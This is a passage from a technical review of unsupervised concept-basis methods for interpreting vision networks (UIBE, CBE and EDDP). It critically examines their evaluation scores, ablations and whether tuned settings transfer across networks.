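Other automated measures start from the example images for a concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts these images into vectors that represent their meaning and computes four scores. *Clarity* measures how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and *polysemanticity* measures whether they contain several distinct themes. *Similarity* compares two concepts, and *redundancy* measures how much a set of concepts repeats itself, which is different from the number of detectors that fire on a patch. User studies checked the first three scores against human perception.

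Scoring clarity and polysemanticity separately distinguishes a detector with two meanings from one with a single broad meaning, which the average CLIP distance alone can't do. Suppose half of a detector's crops show dogs and half show bathtubs, with a distance of 5 within each group and 9 between them. The average over all pairs is about 7, the same as for 100 crops of one loosely defined theme that all lie 7 apart.

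Asking judges to describe a feature as well as rate it helps check whether they agree on what it represents. In a pilot study for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, examined images generated for 100 sparse autoencoder features. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated the set's clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which of three methods had produced it. The study also measured how much the descriptions varied in CLIP's text space, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. If two judges find a feature clear but one writes "wheels" and the other "metal", the disagreement shows up in the variation but not in the ratings.

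The human and AI judges gave their highest ratings to the same method, but they rated only three methods, so this is limited evidence that AI judges can replace people. The study compared ways of drawing a feature, so it doesn't show whether human and AI judges would agree on which of two bases is easier to interpret.

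## The 2023 tests on four networks and against a labelled basis

Doumanoglou and colleagues used S1 and S2 to compare UIBE with the neurons of four networks. On two of these, they also compared it with a basis learned from Broden's labels. With all its losses enabled, UIBE scored better than the neurons on S1 in every network. S2 rose clearly on one of the two networks they studied most closely and barely changed on the other.

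### Results against the neurons

ResNet18 and AlexNet were trained to recognise scenes in Places365, and VGG16 and GoogLeNet to classify images in ImageNet. In each network, Doumanoglou and colleagues studied only the last layer with a spatial grid, which is either a convolutional layer or a max-pooling layer. A max-pooling layer shrinks the grid by keeping the largest value in each small block. They used images from Broden both to learn the bases and to score them.

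The learned basis and the neurons had the same number of directions and competed for the same labels, but only UIBE learned its thresholds.

Most of the runs were ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. The table shows the results for the two networks used in the ablations.

| Inactive classifier loss | Network | S1 compared with the neurons | S2 compared with the neurons |
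|---|---|---|---|
| Off | ResNet18 | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Off | VGG16 | Much lower | Lower |
| On | ResNet18 | Much higher | Clearly higher |
| On | VGG16 | Much higher | About the same |

Doumanoglou and colleagues turned off the inactive classifier loss and tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the maximum margin loss. S1 stayed well below the neurons' score at all three weights. They had expected this, because the search can then produce detectors that never fire, which have an IoU of 0 and add nothing to S1. On ResNet18, these bases had a lower S1 than the neurons but a slightly higher S2, so fewer of their useful detectors can have been duplicates.

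In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues report a later run with the loss on, in which UIBE on ResNet18 scored 60.93 on S1 and 28.39 on S2, 76% and 51% higher than the neurons. The settings of that run may differ from those of 2023, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the gain.

Part of this gain probably comes from the thresholds. The 2025 paper also includes a basis of 448 perpendicular directions for ResNet18, learned with UIBE's losses but balanced differently. Its S1 is 57% higher than that of the 512 neurons, but its mean average precision, which doesn't depend on thresholds, is only 9% higher (0.47 against 0.43). Mean precision is almost the same (0.71 against 0.69), but mean recall is higher (0.30 against 0.20). At the thresholds used, the learned detectors find more of each concept on average, and some neurons might too if their thresholds were lower.

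VGG16's flat S2 is harder to interpret. UIBE may have found no additional concepts there, or it may have found concepts that Broden has no labels for. Broden's many scene labels suit a scene network like ResNet18 better than one that learned to distinguish dog breeds.

### Which settings mattered

The other two ablations concern how much of the data each detector has to cover. UIBE divides a total share of patches, τ, among the detectors and penalises any detector that covers less than its part. Doumanoglou and colleagues set τ to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With 512 detectors, the minimum for each detector ranges from 0.06% to 0.18% of the patches.

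The choice of τ made little difference to S1 on ResNet18 but mattered more on VGG16, where higher values gave higher scores. Doumanoglou and colleagues suspect that the effect of τ depends on the architecture, its training data and how those data relate to Broden. If so, someone with only unlabelled images can't assume that a good value for one network will suit another. In these tests, though, a poor choice reduced the gain in S1 without eliminating it.

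They also sorted the detectors into groups with different minimums, keeping τ at 0.7.

| Number of groups | Minimum share of patches per detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 0.09% or 0.18% |
| 4 | 0.05%, 0.11%, 0.16% or 0.22% |

One group worked better on ResNet18 and four worked better on VGG16, but the differences were small and may be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The test also doesn't show whether minimums matched to real frequencies would help. Even with four groups, the largest minimum was only four times the smallest, while the frequencies of Broden's concepts differ far more.

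Doumanoglou and colleagues ran the method once each on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, with τ at 0.7, one group and the same loss weights as before. They report that the learned basis was more interpretable than the neurons in both networks. This is evidence that the method transfers, since it worked on two more architectures, one trained on each dataset. It is also some evidence that the settings transfer, because nobody tuned them for these networks. But one run per network can't show how close the settings were to optimal.

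For all four networks, the paper also shows example images for concepts that both bases detect. For each concept, it shows four images that most activate the best detector from each basis. These comparisons leave out concepts that only one basis detects, and they share the weakness of all evidence from top-scoring images.

In these experiments, Doumanoglou and colleagues kept the weights of the sparsity and maximum activation losses fixed, and changed the margin weight only with the inactive classifier loss off. They always started from the neuron axes, learned a full rotation and used the last spatial layer. It is therefore unclear whether UIBE helps in earlier layers, or with images less like those in Broden. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens later searched for better settings.

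### A basis learned from labels

The neurons are an easy baseline because nothing in training rewards them for matching Broden's concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues used Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) as a harder one. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method to explain why a network assigns an image to a class. IBD learns one direction for each labelled concept and expresses the class in terms of those directions.

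Zhou and colleagues used the object and part labels in Broden and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images, which left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images. They shrank the annotated outlines to the size of the layer's grid, so that each patch embedding was labelled for the presence or absence of every concept. For each concept, they fitted a logistic classifier, σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), to separate the patches with the concept from those without it. The classifiers are independent because one patch can contain several concepts, such as a wheel and a car.

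Most concepts are rare, so the training sets contained 20 patches without the concept for every patch with it. Zhou and colleagues also used five rounds of *hard negative mining*, which retrains a classifier on the patches it wrongly accepted.

They measured the classifiers by average precision on one fixed set of validation images. All four networks had learned the scenes of Places365.

| Network | Channels | Mean average precision |
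|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 256 | 0.625 |
| VGG16 | 512 | 0.691 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.784 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.804 |

This comparison isolates architecture better than the UIBE experiments do, because all the networks were trained on the same data. VGG16 and ResNet18 also have the same number of channels, yet linear boundaries separate Broden's objects and parts better in ResNet18. A basis of directions may therefore score lower on VGG16 partly because its layer separates the concepts less well.

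To explain a class, IBD takes the weights **w**ₖ that the network's final layer uses for it and writes them as

**w**ₖ = *s*₁**q**₁ + … + *s*ₙ**q**ₙ + **r**

To get each concept direction **q**, IBD subtracts an average from a classifier's weights and rescales the result to length one. The amounts *s* must be positive, because the absence of a concept, such as "not a sofa", is a poor explanation. IBD adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder **r**. In an example for "living room", wall contributed 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, while 40.2% remained unlabelled.

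On ResNet50 the remainder averaged 65.9%, so most of what the final layer relied on lay outside the chosen concepts. A large remainder is expected, because 660 directions can span fewer than a third of the space's 2,048 dimensions. It still shows how much a fixed list of labels can miss, which is one reason to look for directions without labels.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their explanations on people, which the UIBE paper does not do. Online raters saw two explanations of the same prediction and judged which was more reasonable, with 200 judgements for each pair of methods on each network. On average, they preferred IBD's explanations, which use labelled directions, to explanations built from single neurons named by Network Dissection, for AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

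### Why UIBE wins on S1 and IBD on S2

Doumanoglou and colleagues learned IBD bases for their ResNet18 and VGG16 and compared them with the UIBE bases they already had. IBD had 660 directions and UIBE had 512. They relabelled UIBE's directions and the neurons using only object and part names, because IBD has no other labels.

UIBE scored well above IBD on S1, and on VGG16 even the neurons scored well above IBD. On S2, however, IBD scored far above UIBE, especially on ResNet18.

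UIBE, which uses no labels, surprisingly outscores IBD, which is trained on the same labels used to compute the score. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a concept may occupy several directions. IBD can learn only one of these, whereas UIBE can devote several detectors to the same concept, and its sparsity loss encourages them to fire on different patches. They see learning only one direction per concept as a possible limitation of supervised methods, but add that using several also limits UIBE, because each extra direction for one concept leaves fewer for the others.

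A simpler explanation is that duplicates of easy concepts raise S1. Each UIBE detector gets the label that fits it best, so many detectors can share a large, common concept. IBD must have one direction for every concept in the list, including those that are very hard to detect on a coarse grid. An invented example with three detectors per basis shows the same pattern as the real results.

| Concept | IoU of labelled detectors | IoU of unlabelled detectors |
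|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Ladder | 0.03 | None |
| Doorknob | 0.02 | None |
| S1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| S2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

In this example, the labelled basis is better for every concept but still scores worse on S1. This can happen even if sky does not have several directions, because three detectors that each find a different portion of the sky are enough.

The neurons on VGG16 also beat IBD on S1, even though nobody trained them to split a concept across several neurons, which favours this simpler explanation. Duplicates also account for much of UIBE's advantage over the neurons. In the 2025 figures for ResNet18, UIBE leads the neurons by 26.3 points on S1 but by 9.7 on S2. The remaining 16.7 points, or 63% of the lead, come from detectors that share a label with a better detector.

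IBD's thresholds may also handicap it. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the patches with a concept and wrongly accepts 2% of the others. With 20 negatives per positive, its IoU is 0.9/(1 + 0.4) = 0.64. If the concept occurs in one patch in 1,000, the IoU falls to 0.9/(1 + 19.98) = 0.04. Hard negative mining counteracts this drop, so the actual loss is unknown. Zhou and colleagues evaluated IBD by average precision, which avoids this problem.

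A direct test of the several-directions explanation is to merge all detectors with the same label and check whether together they outline the concept better than one supervised direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues did this in 2025 on ResNet18 with EDDP, UIBE's successor. The merged detectors scored 30.77, below the 36.99 EDDP reached when only the best detector for each label was counted, and far below the 54.71 of IBD's supervised directions. Merging raised recall, so detectors with the same label do fire on partly different patches, but it also combined their errors. UIBE's own detectors might behave differently, but this result gives little reason to think that IBD lost on S1 because one direction per concept is too few.

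IBD's lead on S2 is easier to explain, though it too overstates the difference between the methods. IBD has 660 distinct labels by design, while UIBE can have at most 512. Restricting the labels to objects and parts also puts a scene network at a disadvantage. Of the 414 ResNet18 neurons with an IoU above 0.04 in the 2025 paper, 269 are labelled as scenes. Without scene labels, such neurons get their next-best label. If many of UIBE's directions for ResNet18 also match scenes best, that would help explain why IBD's lead was larger on ResNet18 than on VGG16.

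### The angles between labelled directions

The angles between IBD's directions, which average 85.7 degrees on ResNet18 and 88.2 on VGG16, are the only evidence from real networks for UIBE's perpendicularity constraint. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular, so the evidence depends on whether IBD's directions are closer to perpendicular than random ones. The root-mean-square cosine of the angles measures this closeness, and is 0 if every pair is exactly perpendicular. The reported means and standard deviations give its value for both networks.

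| 660 directions in 512 dimensions | Root-mean-square cosine |
|---|---|
| IBD, ResNet18 | 0.100 |
| IBD, VGG16 | 0.058 |
| Random directions | 0.044 |
| Lowest possible value | 0.021 |

Random directions come closer to perpendicular than the labelled ones, and even they are not as spread out as they could be. The last row follows from a general lower bound on the average squared cosine, which is (*n* − *D*)/(*D*(*n* − 1)) for *n* directions in *D* dimensions. The angles are therefore no evidence that training pushed the concept directions towards being perpendicular. In 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues suggested that random vectors being nearly perpendicular in a space this large could explain why another set of angles came out close to 90 degrees without any constraint.

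The averages below 90 degrees are also too consistent to be chance. For random directions, the average over about 217,000 pairs would differ from 90 degrees by about a hundredth of a degree. On ResNet18 the average is more than four degrees below 90, so the directions must lean towards a common direction. This may be because many of the classifiers detect the same general sign that a patch contains a distinct object.

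Some pairs of directions are much closer together than random directions would be, but the largest angles, 99.5 and 100 degrees, are no larger than chance would produce. So no concepts are unusually far apart, though one might have expected mutually exclusive ones to be.

A perpendicular basis can't reproduce the close pairs of concept directions exactly, but the error for a single pair is moderate. The closest pair on ResNet18 is 45.5 degrees apart. Two perpendicular directions can be placed so that each is about 22 degrees from its target, which gives a cosine of 0.93. The error grows when several related concepts lie close together, because turning a direction away from one neighbour may bring it closer to another. The reported figures don't show how many such groups there are.

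## Using the classifier's predictions and reusing settings on another network

UIBE uses only the activations of one layer, so it doesn't tie its directions to the network's predictions. In 2024, Doumanoglou and colleagues added a loss that makes this connection and called the extended method Concept Basis Extraction (CBE). They also used Broden's labels to search for better settings, then tried one network's settings on another.

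### Removing concepts from an image's activations

CBE keeps UIBE's perpendicular directions and four losses, and it leaves the network's weights fixed. It also adds a *classifier loss*, which is calculated in four steps.

1. For each patch embedding **x** and each detector *i*, compute how far the projection lies above the threshold, *d*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **x** − *b*ᵢ.
2. Multiply *d*ᵢ by a soft switch, *v*ᵢ = *d*ᵢσ(5*d*ᵢ). The switch is close to 1 if the detector clearly fires and close to 0 if it clearly doesn't.
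3. Subtract these amounts along their directions, **x**′ = **x** − Σᵢ *v*ᵢ**w**ᵢ.
4. Do this for every patch, pass the altered grid **X**′ through the remaining layers *f*⁺, and compute the entropy *H* of the predicted class probabilities.

The loss is the negative of this entropy, averaged over the images:

*L* = −E[*H*(*f*⁺(**X**′))]

It is lowest when every class gets the same probability, which is 1/365 for a network trained on Places365.

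The table follows one invented patch through the first three steps.

| Detector | Distance above threshold | Switch | Amount subtracted | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Bench | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Person | −1.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.50 |

The tree's projection drops to the threshold, the weak bench response shrinks, and the person is still absent. Because the directions are perpendicular, removing the tree doesn't change the other two projections.

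Doumanoglou and colleagues motivate the loss with the example of a park image. If the network recognises the park by its trees, benches and people, removing those concepts from the activations should leave it unable to decide on a class. If the basis instead consists of directions the network ignores, removing them will barely reduce its confidence. They hoped that a basis found with this loss would match human concepts better, and they tested this. They also hoped it would reveal concepts people don't know about and expose networks that rely on accidental features of their training images, but they tested neither.

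In the two ResNets, each concept adds its average amount times a fixed weight to a class's score. The subtraction therefore lowers the score of class *k* by Σᵢ *v̄*ᵢ(**u**ₖ · **w**ᵢ), where **u**ₖ holds that class's weights in the final layer and *v̄*ᵢ is the average amount removed over all patches. Subtracting a direction that has the same dot product with every class's weights lowers all scores equally, so the probabilities don't change. With 365 classes, at most 364 of ResNet18's 512 dimensions can therefore affect the prediction. The classifier loss favours these dimensions, while UIBE's losses treat all 512 alike.

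But a direction can influence predictions without matching anything people can name. The classifier loss also has a trivial solution. If every detector fired strongly on every patch, the subtraction would move all patches of all images to practically the same point, Σᵢ *b*ᵢ**w**ᵢ. The loss would then be minimal as long as the network's prediction at that point was uncertain, regardless of what the directions represented. UIBE's sparsity loss prevents this by penalising patches on which many detectors fire, so the classifier loss works only when added to UIBE's losses.

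### A search guided by labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues set UIBE's loss weights by hand in 2023, but for CBE they searched for better weights on ResNet18 and VGG16. Before searching, they simplified the method by no longer grouping detectors by minimum share of patches, which had made little difference in the 2023 ablations. They also started with a steeper sigmoid (*M* = 0.5 instead of 4) and lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled.

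The search had three stages and used 70% of Broden's training images. Each trial basis was learned on 70% of those images, and its S2 was computed on the rest. An optimiser from the Nevergrad library selected the next settings to try.

1. The optimiser tuned everything except the classifier loss, which was off, in 100 trials. It used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate settings and combines them into new ones.
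2. With those values fixed, it tried weights between 0.5 and 5 for the classifier loss in 60 trials. This stage covered only ResNet18 and served to find the right order of magnitude.
3. It refined the classifier weight between 0.05 and 0.5 in 20 trials on each network, by repeatedly varying the best value so far.

| Setting | Range | Starting value | Best for ResNet18 | Best for VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
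| Sparsity weight | 1–10 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Maximum activation weight | 1–10 | 5 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Inactive classifier weight | 1–10 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Maximum margin weight | 0.1–10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total share of patches, τ | 0.5–1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Classifier weight | 0.05–0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The inactive classifier weight and τ are almost the same for both networks, but the maximum activation weight is more than twice as high for VGG16. The classifier weight is five times as high for ResNet18, and about seven times as high relative to the sparsity weight. For VGG16, the classifier weight ended up at the bottom of its range, so an even smaller value might have worked better, and the new loss may have been of almost no use for that network.

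Some of these differences may be due to chance. A hundred trials is not many for tuning five settings, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much S2 varies under the same settings. The search also never adjusted the other weights after turning on the classifier loss, so it could have missed better combinations.

### Scores on three networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues used the best settings to learn new bases on all of Broden's training images, then scored those bases on its validation images, which they had not used in the search. For ResNet50, which classifies actions, they reused ResNet18's settings without tuning.

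| Network | Basis | S1 | S2 | S2 compared with the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Neurons | 35.52 | 18.26 | |
| ResNet18 | UIBE | 60.93 | 28.39 | +55% |
| ResNet18 | CBE | 69.43 | 31.53 | +73% |
| VGG16 | Neurons | 34.72 | 11.86 | |
| VGG16 | UIBE | 47.58 | 11.69 | −1% |
| VGG16 | CBE | 48.96 | 12.11 | +2% |
| ResNet50 | Neurons | 90.82 | 16.24 | |
| ResNet50 | UIBE | 124.73 | 18.47 | +14% |
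| ResNet50 | CBE | 131.73 | 26.94 | +66% |

CBE has the highest scores on every network, but the size of its lead varies widely. On ResNet50, its S2 is 45.8% higher than UIBE's, and its S1 5.6% higher. On ResNet18, the gains over UIBE are 11% for S2 and 14% for S1. On VGG16 they are 3–4%, which is hardly more than the variation between two of the group's papers, where scores for the same ResNet18 neurons differ by 2.6%. The VGG16 results are therefore little evidence that the new loss helps, even though VGG16 had its own settings.

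UIBE's gain in S2 over the neurons is just as uneven across the three networks. S2 rose by 55% on one and 14% on another, and fell slightly on the third. S1 rose by at least 37% on all three, but S1 also counts duplicates.

### More detectors for the network's own task

For the two ResNets, the paper also lists how many detectors pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 and how many distinct labels those detectors have. The table gives both numbers for ResNet50, with the number of detectors first.

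| Category | Neurons | UIBE | CBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 336 / 86 | 140 / 73 | 1,082 / 120 |
| Objects | 295 / 35 | 289 / 39 | 403 / 44 |
| Scenes | 126 / 43 | 332 / 42 | 104 / 52 |
| Textures | 357 / 27 | 665 / 39 | 37 / 25 |
| Colours | 0 / 0 | 99 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Parts and materials | 21 / 6 | 57 / 7 | 31 / 8 |
| Total | 1,135 / 197 | 1,582 / 203 | 1,658 / 250 |

UIBE had fewer action detectors than the neurons and used many of its directions for textures. The classifier loss reversed this in CBE, where more than half of the 2,048 directions detect an action, with an average of nine detectors per action. CBE has 47 more distinct labels than UIBE, which equals its gain in action labels because gains and losses in the other categories cancel out.

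ResNet18, which classifies scenes, shows a similar shift. Scene detectors rose from 117 with UIBE to 258 with CBE, and distinct scenes from 110 to 135, while distinct objects fell from 53 to 46. UIBE and the neurons each detect 201 distinct concepts on this network, so UIBE's 55% lead over the neurons in S2 comes almost entirely from outlining concepts better.

Doumanoglou and colleagues find these shifts plausible, since an action network should represent actions and a scene network should represent scenes. A less favourable interpretation is that the new detectors respond to the evidence for a whole class rather than to the simpler concepts that make it up. The classifier loss draws directions towards whatever separates the network's classes, and on both ResNets many of the concept labels are the same kind of thing as those classes. A detector for "swimming" does little to explain why a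 network predicted "swimming", whereas detectors for water and bare arms would explain more.

The way people annotate actions makes this overlap more likely. *Identifying Interpretable Action Concepts in Deep Networks* (Ramakrishnan, Monfort and colleagues, 2019) extended Broden with the action labels used for ResNet50. *Multi-Moments in Time* (2019) describes how workers annotated a Broden extension of this kind. They looked at single frames from three video collections, including Moments in Time, and marked the regions most important for recognising the action. These labels outline the evidence for an action, which the classifier loss also favours.

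This could also be why VGG16 gained so little, since detectors for ImageNet classes that Broden doesn't label would add little to the scores. The paper doesn't compare the learned directions with the class weights in each ResNet's final layer, which would show how many directions simply represent a class. It also doesn't measure whether CBE's directions influence predictions more than UIBE's do.

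### What one successful reuse can show

ResNet50 was a fairly demanding test of ResNet18's settings. It has four times as many channels and was trained on a different task, and its concept dataset had additional images and labels. Because of the extra channels, the same τ set a lower minimum for each detector, 0.04% of the patches instead of 0.18%. CBE still beat the neurons by a wide margin on both scores, so the settings were useful without being tuned to ResNet50.

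Doumanoglou and colleagues didn't search for the best settings for ResNet50, so the test doesn't show how close the reused settings came to them. They also didn't try VGG16's settings on ResNet50, or either network's settings on the other. The only successful reuse is therefore a single run between two networks from the same architecture family. Someone with an unlabelled network of another design would have two recommended sets of values, whose classifier weights differ by a factor of five, and no rule for choosing between them.

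It is also unclear how much of the 45.8% gain comes from the classifier loss, because the paper doesn't state which loss weights the UIBE baseline used on ResNet50. If it used the hand-set weights from 2023, the comparison measures the combined effect of the new loss and better weights for the old losses.

A more basic objection is that the settings for ResNet18 and VGG16 were chosen using labels, to give a high S2 on Broden. Using separate images for the final scores prevents the settings from fitting particular photographs, but not from fitting Broden's list of concepts. The scores for those two networks therefore show what CBE can achieve when tuned with labels, which is more than a user without labels can expect.

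*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) makes this objection to a related field, where researchers train networks to represent each factor in an image, such as shape or colour, by a separate number. It argues that showing good settings exist is not enough, because users without labels can't find them. Doumanoglou and colleagues have a reasonable reply, which is that labels are needed only once. They offer their best values as a starting point for networks without annotated concepts, which works only if good settings carry over to those networks.

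The 2018 study tested that assumption with six methods, six settings for each, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. It compared the setting that scored best in one run with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and by the same measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the measure changed too. Good settings carried over reliably only between two nearly identical datasets.

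Settings may transfer better for CBE than those figures suggest. The methods in the study train whole networks from random starting weights, and the random seed strongly affected the results. CBE always starts from the neuron axes of a trained network, so its runs may vary less. Even so, a single successful transfer is weak evidence, because if reuse beats a random choice 59.3% of the time, one success is more likely than not even when the settings hardly carry over.

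Another answer to the objection is to choose settings without labels. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders, selecting a loss weight by how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and by a label-free score of how uniform each feature's meaning is. Measures that use labels then remain an independent check. Reconstruction can't be used to choose settings for UIBE or CBE, because a full rotation rebuilds the activations perfectly whatever the settings. A score such as the CLIP distance could be used instead, and would have let Doumanoglou and colleagues keep S2 for the final evaluation.

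In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when a sparse autoencoder for a language model allows too few or too many active features per word fragment, its learned directions mix several underlying features. They propose a measure for finding the right number for a given training set without labels. If CBE's sparsity weight has a similar effect, reusing a wrong value could produce misleading directions, and a user without labels might not notice.

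By 2025 Doumanoglou and colleagues had replaced the classifier loss and turned most of the other losses into constraints with target values, partly to reduce the need for tuning. Two losses still had weights, which were 2.6 for a modified sparsity loss and 0.25 for the replacement for the classifier loss. They used these weights, the best values from the ResNet18 search, on all five networks, including VGG16, for which the best values in the 2024 search were 3.7 and 0.05.

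## Encoding and decoding directions tested on five networks

EDDP, the 2025 method, learns two directions for each concept instead of one and no longer requires the directions to be perpendicular. In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested it on ResNet18, EfficientNet, Inception-v3, VGG16 and ResNet50. No other test of UIBE or its successors covers as many architectures.

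### Reading and writing a concept

A concept detector shows where a concept occurs. To find out how the concept affects the network's prediction, a researcher has to change the amount of the concept in the embedding and observe the result. Detecting the concept and changing its amount require different directions whenever something unrelated to the concept also shifts the embedding.

Suppose that grass in a patch adds α times the direction **s** = (1, 0) to the embedding, and bright light adds β times **d** = (0.6, 0.8):

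**x** = α**s** + β**d**

Here **s** is the *encoding direction* of grass, also called its signal, and **d** is a *distractor*. The *decoding direction* **w** is used to read off the amount of grass. That reading must not change with the light, so **w** must be perpendicular to **d**. Scaled so that **w** · **s** = 1, **w** is (1, −0.75).

| Patch | Grass α | Light β | Embedding | Projection onto **s** | Projection onto **w** |
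|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn in shade | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Lawn in sun | 2 | 5 | (5, 4) | 5 | 2 |
| Wall in sun | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 |

Reading along **s** ranks the sunlit wall above the shaded lawn, while **w** gives the right amount of grass in all three cases. For writing, **s** is the correct direction. Adding **w** to the wall's embedding instead gives (4, 3.25), which contains about 1.6 units of grass but also lowers the light from 5 units to about 4.1. If the prediction then changes, either the added grass or the reduced light could be the cause.

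Most supervised methods, including IBD, learn only a decoding direction, which is the direction a classifier uses to detect a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* found that when a classifier is fitted to separate patches with a concept from patches without it, distractors can make its direction diverge from the one that represents the concept. UIBE and CBE also learn only decoding directions. CBE's classifier loss subtracts concepts along these directions, so it may remove more than the concepts.

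Explaining a single prediction requires both directions. In a network that ends with an average over positions and one linear layer, a concept's contribution to a class score is its amount in each patch, read with **w**, times the dot product of **s** with the class's weights. Doumanoglou and colleagues used this method to break down a ResNet18 prediction of "baseball field", and the concepts accounted for all but 0.28 points of the 19.7-point class score. But the breakdown requires a correction for imperfectly learned directions, and this correction reversed the sign of the contribution for several concepts, including sky, wall and train.

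### Estimating the encoding direction

If a detector reads the amount *z* = **w** · **x** correctly, an older formula recovers the encoding direction from it:

**ŝ** = cov(**x**, *z*)/var(*z*)

For each channel, this is the slope of a straight-line fit of the channel's value against *z*. In the grass example, if light is independent of grass, channel 1 rises by 1 for each unit of grass and channel 2 stays the same on average, which gives (1, 0).

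Real patches contain many concepts, so the full model is **x** = **Sα** + **Dβ** + **c**. The columns of **S** are encoding directions, those of **D** are distractors, and **c** is a constant shared by all patches. When concepts exclude one another, the formula's estimates mix their directions. Patches with a lot of "car" have little "tree", so across all patches the estimate for "car" includes some of the "tree" direction with a minus sign. EDDP avoids this by using only the patches on which the car detector fires, almost none of which contain trees.

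This works if the amounts of different concepts are independent within the selected patches. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume they are, but this is doubtful for concepts that occur together. If patches with more car also tend to have more wheel, the estimated "car" direction will include some "wheel".

The detector must also not respond to other concepts, so an additional loss penalises overlap between one concept's decoding direction and another's encoding direction, measured as the root-mean-square cosine over all such pairs. This value settled near 0.02 with the loss and near 0.1 without it. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider even 0.1 close to perpendicular, but it is more than twice the 0.044 expected for random directions in 512 dimensions. No loss addresses the distractors directly, because the method never estimates them.

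### Letting the directions go free

Like UIBE, EDDP searches for detectors of which only a few fire on each patch, whereas PCA and NMF reconstruct the activations. Unlike UIBE, it allows the detectors to point at any angle to one another. It also no longer standardises the projections, so each detector has its own threshold and steepness.

Without those restrictions, detectors can more easily end up in poor solutions, so EDDP adds two losses. One limits how many patches a detector may cover and puts most weight on the detector that exceeds the limit by the most. The other, *focal sparsity loss*, replaces UIBE's unweighted average of the entropy with a weighted one. The weight is near 0 for a patch with one clear detector and near 1 for a patch on which many detectors respond, so training concentrates on the patches that are hardest to assign.

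### Matching uncertain concepts to uncertain predictions

CBE subtracted the concepts it detected in an image and rewarded directions when this made the network's class prediction uncertain. It did not alter absent concepts, although a missing concept can also be evidence about the class. For example, a photograph without a bed is unlikely to show a bedroom.

*Uncertainty Region Alignment*, which replaces CBE's classifier loss, moves every patch towards the point where all detectors are undecided. In the earlier park example, CBE lowered the tree's projection to its threshold but left "person" 1.5 below the "person" threshold. EDDP would also raise "person" towards that threshold. The altered activations then go through the rest of the network, and the loss is again the negative entropy of the predicted class probabilities.

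There are two variants. EDDP-U moves each patch by the shortest route, with the shift

**dx** = (**W**ᵀ)⁺(**W**ᵀ**x** − **b**)

where the columns of **W** are the decoding directions, **b** holds the thresholds and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which solves the equations with the smallest possible shift. EDDP-C allows only shifts along the encoding directions, **dx** = **Ŝ**(**W**ᵀ**Ŝ**)⁺(**W**ᵀ**x** − **b**), and also uses the loss on overlaps between decoding and encoding directions. In practice, Doumanoglou and colleagues got better results by moving patches only 10% to 50% of the way, at random.

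When a basis has as many directions as channels and the directions are independent, all the thresholds meet at a single point, and both formulas reduce to **dx** = **x** − (**W**ᵀ)⁻¹**b**. The two variants then move patches identically, so any large difference between them should come from the overlap loss or the extra training that goes with it.

### Targets in place of weights

UIBE adds up its losses with fixed weights, which makes it hard to predict how low each loss will end up. EDDP minimises 2.6 × focal sparsity + 0.25 × uncertainty alignment and gives every other loss a target. For each target, the optimiser keeps a multiplier that works like a loss weight and grows while the loss is above its target.

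A target value for a loss is easier to interpret than a loss weight. For example, the maximum activation loss must average at most 0.8. For a patch with a single active detector, a loss of 0.8 corresponds to an output of 2^−0.8 ≈ 0.57, just above the level at which the detector fires.

The two weights and most targets were the same for all five networks, but some settings varied.

| Network | Target for margin loss | Patches per detector | Passes with perpendicular directions | Passes with free directions |
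|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5 | 400–50,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| VGG16 | 5 | 400–50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| EfficientNet | 5 | 520–65,000 | 800 | 3,500 |
| Inception-v3 | 6 | 520–65,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| ResNet50 | 6 | 920–75,000 | 1,300 | 2,600 |

Training first keeps the directions perpendicular, as in CBE, and then drops that constraint. EDDP-C adds a last stage that trains the encoding and decoding directions together. Learning rates vary by network. Doumanoglou and colleagues set the limits on patches from statistics of the concept datasets. They attribute their other choices to earlier work and preliminary experiments, but don't say whether Broden's labels guided those experiments.

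EDDP requires each detector to cover far fewer patches than UIBE did in 2023. If Broden yields about three million patches, UIBE's minimum for each of 512 detectors was roughly 4,000, ten times EDDP's. The lower minimum makes detectors for rare concepts more likely, which may explain part of the rise in S2.

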